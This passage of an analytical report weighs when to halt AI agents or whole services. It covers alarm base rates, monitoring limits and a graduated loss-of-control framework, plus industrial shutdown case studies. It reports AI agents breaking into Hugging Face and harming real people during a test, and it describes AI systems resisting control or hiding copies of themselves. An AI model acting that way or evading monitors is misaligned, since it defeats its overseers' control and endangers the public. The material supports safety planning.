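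An alarm like this is still useful evidence, because it raises the probability of danger about a thousandfold, from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent. Catching every dangerous run instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change that result. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the probability to 9 per cent. A second monitor, equally accurate and entirely independent, would raise it to about 91 per cent if it also flagged the run. Real monitors are rarely that independent, because a harmless task that looks strange to one will probably look strange to the other.

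Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed about half of the simulated attacks in tests involving an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. When a monitor misses half of all dangerous runs, the absence of an alert only halves the probability that a run is dangerous. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Companies also can't count on monitoring to improve as models do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that when AISI tested new models before their release, many of the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected.

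OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That is an encouraging sign for detection, but it doesn't show how many other alarms the team would have received that week.

False alarms also make people trust warnings less. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Security specialists have long known that burglars have a better chance during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

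A warning service can respond by issuing fewer warnings. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that becomes more willing to obey as warnings become more reliable. In their simplest case, where forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is 58 per cent even for a precaution so cheap that *C*/*L* is close to zero. They note that the UK's severe weather service used a 60 per cent threshold for its early warnings. But when dangerous events in the model were rare and the public was very impatient, raising the threshold cut the average cost by less than 5 per cent.

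Staying quiet is therefore a poor remedy for alarm fatigue about rare catastrophes. Another approach is to respond in ways that don't require people to stay patient with alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. If a stop costs little enough, a company can also automate it, so that nobody has to keep believing the alarm.

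The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on whether the owner could survive the worst loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studied a hazard such as frost that strikes on one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the forecaster gave false alarms on 8 per cent of harmless days. The extreme loss, a level that users would rarely exceed, was lowest at 23 per cent. The gap between these two rates widens as the hazard becomes rarer. The threshold *C*/(*eL*) minimises the average loss, so a society that could not recover from the worst case has a reason to shut a system down at a somewhat lower probability.

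### What a clean record proves

The 1 per cent result depends on the assumption that one run in 100,000 is dangerous, but nobody has measured that rate. The table below shows how the result changes with different rates for the same monitor.

| Share of runs that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

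Years of operation without a disaster can narrow the range of plausible risk, and a simple statistical rule gives the upper limit. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who claimed that their operations carried no risk because none of their patients had yet died.

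After 1,000 days without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk of one is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent a day. Over a year, that compounds to 1 − 0.997³⁶⁵, or about two in three. Bringing the limit below 1 per cent a year from the record alone would take about 300 years without a disaster. Counting runs instead of days doesn't lower the yearly limit. A service that carries out 100,000 runs a day will have 100 million clean runs after 1,000 days, which gives a limit of 3 in 100 million for each run, but it will carry out another 36.5 million runs in the following year.

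The highest yearly risk reasonably consistent with the record is two in three, but the true risk may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using such upper limits to compare options, because combining several of them compounds the pessimism. Someone who used the upper limit for *p* in the stopping rule, but ordinary estimates for the other values, would stop far too readily.

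*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a figure closer to a best guess. It assumes that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. If the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 days without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and the chance of at least one failure in the next year is 365/1,365, or about 27 per cent.

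They were writing about software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants, where regulators set very strict targets. A common target for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With no other evidence, engineers would have to watch a system run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have a 50% chance that it would run for another billion. They thought better statistics could not help much, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. Any further confidence has to come from other sources, such as a simple design or long experience with nearly identical products.

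General-purpose AI lacks both of those, and a safety record is even weaker evidence when the model is new. Suppose a company has released ten models, all of them safe. If each release is like an independent draw from the same population, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will be safe too, or a risk of about 8 per cent that it won't. That estimate is optimistic, because the new model may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

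A model's track record can also become less informative without a new release. Reliability depends on both the product and its environment, so a year of safe answers in a chat window is poor evidence of how the same model will behave with access to email and a bank account. Repairs can have the same effect, because an attempt to fix one fault may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time.

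Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the argument and found that it still held. Faster computers had allowed far more simulated testing, but engineers then had to question whether the simulation and the program that marked the results were correct. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. AI companies can run enormous numbers of tests and so learn a lot about the dangers their tests can provoke and detect, but an unknown threat may not be one of those dangers.

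### Ending one run or stopping the service

If the probability of danger could be off by a factor of a hundred, it makes sense to look for a response that is worthwhile across the whole range, and ending one suspicious run often is. Suppose ending a run wastes $1,000 of work, and a dangerous run does $10 million of damage on average, half of which the stop would prevent. Stopping is then justified if the probability of danger is above $1,000 divided by $5 million, or 0.02 per cent. An alarm that is real 1 per cent of the time is at fifty times the threshold, and even the 0.1 per cent in the bottom row of the table is enough. In the earlier example of ten million runs, ending every flagged run would cost about $10 million and prevent nearly $500 million of damage, although 99 per cent of the stops would be unnecessary.

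The same alarm is almost no reason to stop the whole service. Stopping it would cost $500 million, more than the damage the run could do even if the alarm were certainly real. A full stop makes sense only if the alarm points to a much larger danger, such as a fault in the model that affects every run and could do $100 billion of damage. If one dangerous run in a thousand were the first sign of such a fault, the probability of a fault given this alarm would be about 0.001 per cent. That probability would have to be 1 per cent, a thousand times higher, to justify stopping the service.

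Further evidence can justify a wider shutdown. Similar alarms from unrelated customers would suggest a common cause, and so would a flagged run that continued after staff tried to end it. Ending a flagged run early gives investigators time to look for such signs, since they can examine its logs while the rest of the service continues.

Even when the evidence passes the threshold for a full stop, a narrower measure may be better. Suppose investigators now put the chance of a $100 billion danger at 3 per cent. Cutting off the agents' internet access would cost $50 million and prevent 40 per cent of the damage. Stopping the service would cost $500 million and prevent 50 per cent. Both are better than doing nothing. But the full stop would cost $450 million more to prevent another $10 billion of damage, so it is the better choice only if the chance of the danger is above 4.5 per cent. At 3 per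 cent, the company should cut off internet access and leave the service running.

In general, a broad measure is better than a narrow one when *p* exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. This is the economic case for a graduated response. That case fails when the narrow measure is unlikely to work, for example because the agents have already copied themselves to machines they can use without the company's connection. The narrow measure then prevents almost nothing, and the threshold for the broad one falls back towards 1 per cent.

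### Graduated response to a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a graduated response for the most serious cases. It follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in defining a loss of control as a situation where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Response plans are for the extremely costly cases, because no plan will help if control can't be regained. The only useful work against that outcome is done beforehand, by making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over.

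Gruetzemacher divides incidents by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for other reasons, for instance because many agents react to one another faster than people can follow. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, automatic stops that operators install in advance and can reset quickly, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices collapse. Adversarial incidents call for deliberate steps of increasing severity, with a higher authority approving each one. Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure is worth shutting down to contain them.

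| Class | Reach of the response | If an AI system is resisting control | If control was lost by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic stops; limits on what agents may do without human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks; denying computing power | Shutdowns ordered by regulators; emergency limits on computing |
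| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns across several countries |

The two kinds of response also end differently. Operators can reset a circuit-breaker once they have separated the systems that were reacting to one another, though Gruetzemacher would have them restart in a restricted safe mode. In an adversarial incident, he would keep each measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because a contained AI system may have hidden copies of itself. Restoring the network too soon would recreate the danger.

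Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves them for an imminent loss of human power over the future, and requires extremely high confidence that the danger is real. The stopping rule sets a similar requirement: if a shutdown would do half as much harm as it would prevent, the danger has to be more likely than not. Gruetzemacher also considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But he concedes that such high confidence may be hard to reach quickly. Delay reduces the share of the loss that a shutdown can prevent, so by the time the evidence is good enough, a Class 2 shutdown may no longer prevent enough harm to justify it.

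Preparation can ease this problem by making a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher proposes more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the harm would be manageable. In the earlier example, backup systems that cut the cost of stopping the service from $500 million to $50 million would lower the threshold from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the owner could act on evidence ten times weaker.

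The framework is hardest to apply at the start of an unfamiliar incident. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of its scope, so the framework has no numerical thresholds. Responders also need to know whether an AI system is resisting control to choose between the framework's two kinds of response, and he acknowledges that a chain of accidents among tightly connected systems can resemble a deliberate attack. Responders who don't know which kind of incident they face could start with narrow, easily reversed measures, but lift them only after the checks that an adversarial incident would require.

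AISI responded similarly after its own AI agents acted against real people during a cyber security test, an incident it reported in August 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused only its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. By the start of October, it had resumed most of its testing.

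## How well do emergency shutdown systems work in industrial plants and power grids?

The stopping rule assumes that a shutdown happens once somebody orders it. Engineers have measured how often shutdowns fail in industrial plants. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations have had automatic shutdown systems for decades, and their operators test the equipment on a schedule and log its faults. The results show that the systems work well against the dangers their designers anticipated. Incidents at two nuclear plants, a petrochemical plant and the power grid of Spain and Portugal show how such systems can fail in other circumstances.

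### How a safety instrumented system works

Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures something that indicates danger, such as the pressure in a tank. A logic unit compares the measurement with a fixed limit, called the trip point. If the measurement passes the trip point, the logic unit closes a valve to stop the flow of material or opens a breaker to cut off electricity.

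Suppose a tank normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar and would burst at 20. An ordinary controller keeps the pressure near 10 by adjusting a feed valve. The safety system has its own sensor, logic unit and valve, and it closes that valve at 15 bar whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers keep the two systems separate because a fault in the ordinary controls is a likely cause of rising pressure. If both relied on one sensor and it stuck at 10 bar, the controller could keep filling the tank and the safety system would never react.

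The trip point has to be high enough that harmless fluctuations don't keep stopping the plant, as they would at 11 bar, and low enough that the valve closes before the tank bursts, which might not happen at 19 bar. The logic unit responds to high pressure whatever the cause, so the system can prevent even an unforeseen accident, provided that the accident raises the pressure.

In systems that stop by default, a spring may close a valve unless compressed air holds it open. In the reactors Westinghouse built in the United States, electricity holds the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in when breakers cut the current. Nuclear engineers call this emergency stop a scram.

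### The probability of failure on demand

A safety valve may go unused for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests the valve or an emergency occurs. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. If such failures occur at a rate of λ a year and technicians test the system every *T* years, a fault that arises between two tests will on average arise halfway through the interval and stay hidden for *T*/2. The share of time that the system spends out of action, without anyone knowing, is therefore about:

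λ*T*/2

This is also the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any time the plant needs the safety system. Lundteigen and Rausand give both interpretations in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The approximation is good when λ*T* is below about 0.1.

Suppose a system has 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year, or one a century, and technicians test it every year. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, or one in 200. If the plant needs the system once in ten years, an accident happens 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or about once in 2,000 years. If technicians test the same equipment only every ten years, the probability of failure rises to about 0.05 and the accident happens about once in 200 years.

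These sums are correct only if a test finds every fault. A technician may check that a valve moves without checking that it seals. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, accounts for this by splitting the formula in two. On average, faults that the test can find stay hidden for half a test interval, while faults that it misses stay hidden for half the system's lifetime. If yearly tests miss one fault in ten and the system is in service for 20 years, the faults that the tests can find contribute 0.0045 and the missed faults contribute 0.01. The total, 0.0145, is nearly three times the original figure, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the missed faults.

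International standards use this probability to grade safety systems into four safety integrity levels. A level 1 system fails between one time in 10 and one in 100, and a level 4 system between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The system in the example would be level 2 with perfect tests and level 1 with imperfect ones.

Nobody can complete this calculation for an unknown threat, because nobody knows how often the threat will occur. Engineers can still measure the probability of failure on demand, since, as Lundteigen and Rausand remark, it does not depend on how often demands occur. But they have to multiply it by the demand rate to get an accident rate. If the threat appears once a decade, the yearly tested system lets through one accident in 2,000 years. If it appears once a century, the system lets through one in 20,000 years.

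The one-in-200 figure covers only dangers that push the measurement past the trip point. If one demand in 100 is of an unfamiliar kind that the sensors don't register, the accident rate rises to about one in 670 years. Better equipment would not remove this difficulty. Even a system that never broke down would allow one accident in 1,000 years, because it would not react to the unfamiliar demands.

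### Spare sensors and spurious trips

Engineers can reduce both missed dangers and spurious trips by installing several sensors and setting a voting rule. The table shows results for sensors with the same failure rate and yearly tests as in the earlier example, calculated with formulas from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a presentation by the 61508 Association, an industry group. One column assumes that the sensors fail independently. The next assumes that 10 per cent of failures have a common cause that affects every sensor at once, such as a technician giving them all the same wrong setting.

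| What it takes to trip the system | Failure on demand, independent sensors | Failure on demand, 10% common cause | Spurious trips compared with one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | The same |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,900 | About twice as many |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | Far fewer |
| Any two of three sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | Far fewer |

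If either of two sensors can stop the plant, a fault in either can also stop it needlessly. Requiring both to agree prevents most needless shutdowns, but the system is then twice as likely as a single sensor to miss a real danger. Requiring two out of three to agree is a good compromise, especially when the calculation includes faults that make several sensors fail at once, because it is then almost as safe as letting either of two sensors stop the plant.

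Failures with a common cause also limit the benefit of spare equipment. They account for about 95 per cent of the remaining failures on demand in the either-of-two arrangement, so a third or fourth identical sensor would hardly help. Identical sensors also miss the same unfamiliar dangers, so sensors that measure different things, such as temperature and pressure, offer more protection.

### The record of nuclear plants

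Nuclear regulators have collected unusually detailed data on shutdown equipment. Eide, Calley and colleagues (1999), in *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984*, studied the automatic shutdown systems of 53 US plants from 1984 to 1995. They reviewed about 15,000 reports, about 1,000 of which described actual, relevant component failures. Complete system failures are too rare to count, so they estimated how often each component failed and then used a fault tree, a model of which combinations of failures would prevent the reactor from shutting down.

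The automatic shutdown system has an estimated average probability of failure on demand of 2.2 in 100,000, or about one in 45,000. If an operator also presses the manual shutdown button, the estimate falls to about one in 185,000. The button helps this much because its signal bypasses two electronic cards that account for most of the automatic system's failures.

Each of these cards fails on about one demand in 2,900. If they failed independently, both would fail on the same demand once in nearly nine million demands. Eide and colleagues allowed for common causes and estimated one in 100,000, which makes up almost half of the automatic system's total failure probability. Common causes of all kinds contribute about 95 per cent of that total.

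The estimate for the two cards rests on very little direct experience. The study counted no case in which both had failed together. It left out one from 1989, when maintenance work disabled both cards while the reactor was already shut down and staff found the fault before restarting. Eide and colleagues therefore had to use data from other components, and they acknowledge that their starting assumptions about common causes can change the result significantly. Their uncertainty range runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 18,000, which is still a very low probability of failure. Although the system was mature, most earlier plant studies had wrongly expected the breakers to be its weakest point. The breakers contributed less than 10 per cent of the estimated failure probability.

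The study excluded spurious trips. Counts of actual scrams give only an upper limit on them, because the counts include scrams that operators ordered by hand and scrams that were needed. According to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on an industry website, the US fleet had 69 scrams in its worst year, 2013, and averaged 41 a year over the last five full years. The fleet has a little over 90 reactors, so that average is less than one scram per reactor every two years.

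The official US indicator doesn't isolate spurious trips either. It counts unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, including both manual and automatic scrams, according to the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2026). Regulators use it to track initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident. An unnecessary scram costs money and puts the plant through an abrupt change during which other safety equipment has to work.

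If all 41 scrams a year were genuine demands, and every reactor had equipment as good as Westinghouse's, the automatic system would fail somewhere in the US fleet about once in 1,100 years. That figure may change as many plants replace older electronics with digital controls, because spare copies of a program offer no protection against an error they all contain. In June 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* still described common-cause failures and producing sound reliability estimates as challenges for digital systems.

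### Chernobyl: a shutdown that added power

At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the button that should have shut down the fourth reactor. In a timeline from Nuclear Engineering International, alarms for a runaway rise in power came on three seconds later. The operating log recorded severe shocks and noted that the control rods had stopped before they were fully inserted.

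The rods had a design fault. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons, which slowed the nuclear reaction. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, hung below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Engineers call this the positive scram effect. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in completely.

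In 1986, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. Its 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident*, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The group concluded that the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but added that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off a very similar accident in a reactor in that condition. It also dropped its 1986 claim that an automatic trip, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor; that trip would have inserted the same rods as the scram.

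This danger was already known in 1986. Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had identified the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but he made none, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. The IAEA attributes this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. A routine test that only timed the rods' descent would not have revealed the problem, because the rods could move as intended and still make the reactor more dangerous for the first few seconds.

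### Fukushima: a reactor that stayed hot

The shutdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan worked. When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the chain reaction stopped within seconds. But the radioactive material it left behind continued to decay and give off heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after a shutdown and about 1 per cent a few hours later. In a reactor that produces 2,400 megawatts of heat, as two of the Fukushima units each roughly did, 1 per cent is 24 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 40 tonnes of water an hour.

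The earthquake had already cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. Cooling failed in all three reactors, and their cores melted.

Pressing the button ends a reactor's chain reaction, but people still have to supply electricity and water for days or longer to keep the reactor safe. US researchers therefore assess the backup supply as a separate system. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), for example, assesses emergency power at US reactors from 1998 to 2024. The figure of one in 45,000 for Westinghouse reactors covers only the first step, getting the rods into the core.

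### Triton: an attack on the safety system

Engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying how often the safety system is needed by the probability that it is out of action. This is correct only if the two are independent. An attacker who can disable the safety system and then disturb the plant makes the probability of failure on demand close to one, however well the equipment performed in its last test. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

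Voting among processors offers limited protection against this kind of attack. Each controller had three processors, which guards against the breakdown of any one, but all three ran the same program. An intruder who changed that program would have changed it for all three.

The safety system was also not separated well enough from the rest of the plant. Its controllers were separate devices, but the intruders could reach them over the plant's network, through a computer that engineers used to program them. Even when two systems have different sensors and valves, an intruder can sometimes reach both through the same network.

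Investigators concluded that the attackers' code failed a check in which the processors compare their programs, and that this caused the accidental shutdown that exposed the malware. The plant was fortunate that the attackers made a mistake, but it also benefited from a rule of stopping when processors disagree.

### The Iberian blackout: protection that spread the failure

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within about 90 seconds. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some in Spain for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from an official investigation by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

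Protective devices disconnect power stations from the grid when high voltage could damage their equipment. But many of Spain's power stations were also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of AC power that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. When a station disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected.

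The sequence was too fast for people to interrupt. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within another two seconds it lost 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected. Spain had equipment called shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch it on by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of its capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

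The voltage limits at which power stations disconnected made the cascade more likely. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. This left a gap of at most 5 kilovolts between the highest permitted grid voltage and the point where stations could disconnect. Some stations had set their limits lower than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

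It is harder to say how much of the cascade came from wrong settings, because investigators could not establish the cause of most of the early trips, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Even a station that disconnected at the proper limit protected itself in a way that harmed the grid, so correcting every setting would have reduced the danger without removing it. US grid engineers also worry about protective equipment that operates wrongly. Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* describes such errors as a risk to the grid because they can make an incident more severe.

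Spain and Portugal also had a last line of defence, which automatically cut off customers. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and cutting off customers is the right response to that. The problem in this blackout was excessive voltage. Cutting off customers does not reduce voltage and can even raise it, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Like Triton, the blackout was a new kind of event in a familiar system.

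### Conditions for a dependable shutdown

Low failure probabilities like those at US reactors depend on five conditions, which AI systems may or may not meet. If the conditions aren't met, the figures may be accurate for the equipment but still be a poor measure of the danger.

One condition is a measurable sign of danger that appears early enough to act on. For an unfamiliar threat, the best sign is a quantity close to the harm, since many causes will affect it. Pressure is a good sign for a tank because most ways of bursting a tank raise the pressure first. But a badly corroded tank can burst at 10 bar, so even a well-chosen sign will miss some dangers.

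An emergency shutdown also needs a safe state that the system can reach and stay in. Whether a state is safe depends on what engineers count as part of the system. A power station that disconnects from a failing grid is safe, but the hospitals that depend on the grid may not be. At Fukushima, engineers needed to count the generators and the sea wall as well as the control rods.

The safety layer has to be independent of the normal controls. Separate hardware is enough to protect against random breakdowns. To protect against an intruder or a fault in software that both layers share, the safety layer also needs separate passwords and network connections, and ideally a physical lock that prevents remote reprogramming.

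An emergency shutdown system needs a valve or breaker that acts directly on whatever is causing the harm. A chemical plant has a known number of pipes, and an engineer can put a valve on each. The Iberian grid had many rooftop solar installations that operators mostly could not see or control, so the control room could not have kept them connected. Power Magazine reports that many of them disconnected as the voltage rose, which worsened the imbalance.

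Finally, operators have to test the whole sequence regularly, including the restart. After a blackout, engineers restore a grid in stages, beginning with power stations that can start without outside electricity. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) describes the regulator's report of 30 September 2026 on Spain's recovery. The regulator judged the recovery swift and effective, but found that nobody had ever tested the process comprehensively and that some of the stations in the plan were unavailable when needed. Attempts to restart several regions from their own stations failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The European investigators want realistic restart tests to be compulsory every three years.

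## What happened when infrastructure was halted before the danger was understood?

Automatic trips in plants and power grids act on limits that engineers chose in advance. On four occasions between 2001 and 2025, people decided for themselves to halt air traffic, a fuel pipeline or a carmaker's computers before they knew how large the danger was. In some of these cases, later evidence shows whether a smaller halt would have been enough.

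### US air traffic, 11 September 2001

The US procedures for hijackings did not fit the attacks of 11 September. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, the procedures were based on the assumptions that a hijacked plane would be easy to identify, that officials would have time to consult their superiors, and that the hijackers would not crash the plane on purpose.

Air traffic controllers widened the halt in steps. After a second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03, Boston's control centre stopped departures from the airports it covered, and New York's closed its airspace. At 9:25, a manager at the national Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked headquarters whether to stop take-offs across the country. Executives were still discussing it when the Command Center gave the order itself. At 9:42, staff there learned from the news that a plane had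 struck the Pentagon, and the national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever done before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

Sliney's staff knew of three crashes and a possible bomb on a fourth plane, United 93, but not how many other planes hijackers might control. Some of what they heard was wrong. More than half an hour after American 11 hit the North Tower, officials had reported that it was heading for Washington.

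Ordering every plane to land meant that nobody had to identify the dangerous ones, as a narrower order would have required. Boston controllers tried to identify them and suspected Delta 1989 because it was a Boeing 767 on a transcontinental flight from Boston, like the two planes that had hit the towers. But Delta 1989 was safe, and United 93, which hijackers did control, had left from Newark.

Neither nationwide order could have saved the four hijacked flights. The last of them took off at 8:42, four minutes before the first crash, so even stopping take-offs at the moment of the crash would have been too late. The orders could only have prevented further hijackings, and the Commission's timeline lists no others. Commercial flights began to resume two days later. The cost of the grounding is hard to separate from the cost of the attacks, which would have frightened passengers away even if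 the planes had kept flying.

### European airspace, April 2010

Volcanic ash was a familiar danger to aircraft, having disabled the engines of airliners over Indonesia in 1982 and Alaska in 1989. But nobody had agreed how much ash an engine could safely take in. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, was to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration. The head of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) said in a statement that this guidance assumed there would always be a clear route around the ash. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, ash covered much of Europe and there was no way around it.

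According to the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*, ash reached Scottish airspace early on 15 April, and NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, stopped handling commercial flights in contaminated airspace from midday. National authorities in more than 20 countries declared airspace unavailable, which according to FlightGlobal effectively closed some 300 airports. The authorities may have had more discretion than they thought. Pooley, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said everybody was told ICAO's guidance was a rule, when it was only a recommendation.

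Closing the airspace was simple, but with an ash limit of zero, it could not reopen until the wind carried the ash away. From 16 April, the CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations to find out whether planes could safely fly through slightly denser ash. Engine makers wanted more data before agreeing, so airliners without passengers flew behind an aircraft carrying instruments, and engineers examined the airliners' engines before and after each flight, according to a CAA report. On the evening of 20 April, the CAA's board set a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air and required airlines to inspect engines between flights. UK airspace reopened at 22:00.

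The closures disrupted more than 100,000 flights and 10 million passenger journeys in eight days, according to Eurocontrol figures published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The European Commission estimated that airlines, tour operators and related businesses lost €1.5–2.5 billion. *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions*, an Oxford Economics study for the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated $5 billion in lost economic output up to 24 May. The two figures measure different things, and Airbus had an interest in the result.

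Later research suggests that a narrower closure would have been enough. In *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, the Rolls-Royce engineers Clarkson and Simpson argue that engine damage depends mainly on the dose, which is the concentration of ash multiplied by the time spent in it. They estimate that about 50 minutes at 2 milligrams per cubic metre should not endanger a flight. Pooley said that the ash over Europe never exceeded about 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. At that level, an aircraft would need five and a half hours to take in the same dose, which is longer than most flights within Europe. Its engines might still suffer expensive wear.

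This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. Clarkson and Simpson had only 24 cases of exposure to ash, sand or dust, too few to estimate probabilities reliably. Pooley's figure also conflicts with the CAA's account, in which ash exceeded 2 milligrams per cubic metre over parts of the UK for several days in early May. The conflict may partly reflect a difference between forecast and measured concentrations, since no instrument could measure ash quickly and reliably over a wide area.

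Officials in April 2010 did not have this research. The volcanologist Donald Dingwell told PreventionWeb that nothing was then known about how volcanic ash melts inside a jet engine, which is how it does most of its damage. Some of what officials thought they knew was also wrong. During the crisis, Rolls-Royce drew up a chart that put the ash concentrations in the 1982 and 1989 engine failures at about 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre. *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding of the effects volcanic ash* (Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack, 2016) concluded that about 200 was more plausible. By that estimate, the new limit was about a hundredth of the level that had stopped engines, not a thousandth. That was still a wide margin, but a limit of 200 milligrams could have brought planes down, even though the chart would have shown it as a tenth of the level in the known failures.

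### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), its chief executive's written statement to the Senate, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network just before 5:00 on 7 May 2021. Criminals had encrypted files and wanted money to unlock them. The employee told the control room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles by 6:10.

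The supervisor knew that intruders were in the business network but not whether they had also reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Blount testified that the company probably did not know for days (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Staff also could not rule out a physical attack on the pipeline, so they drove more than 29,000 miles along it looking for damage.

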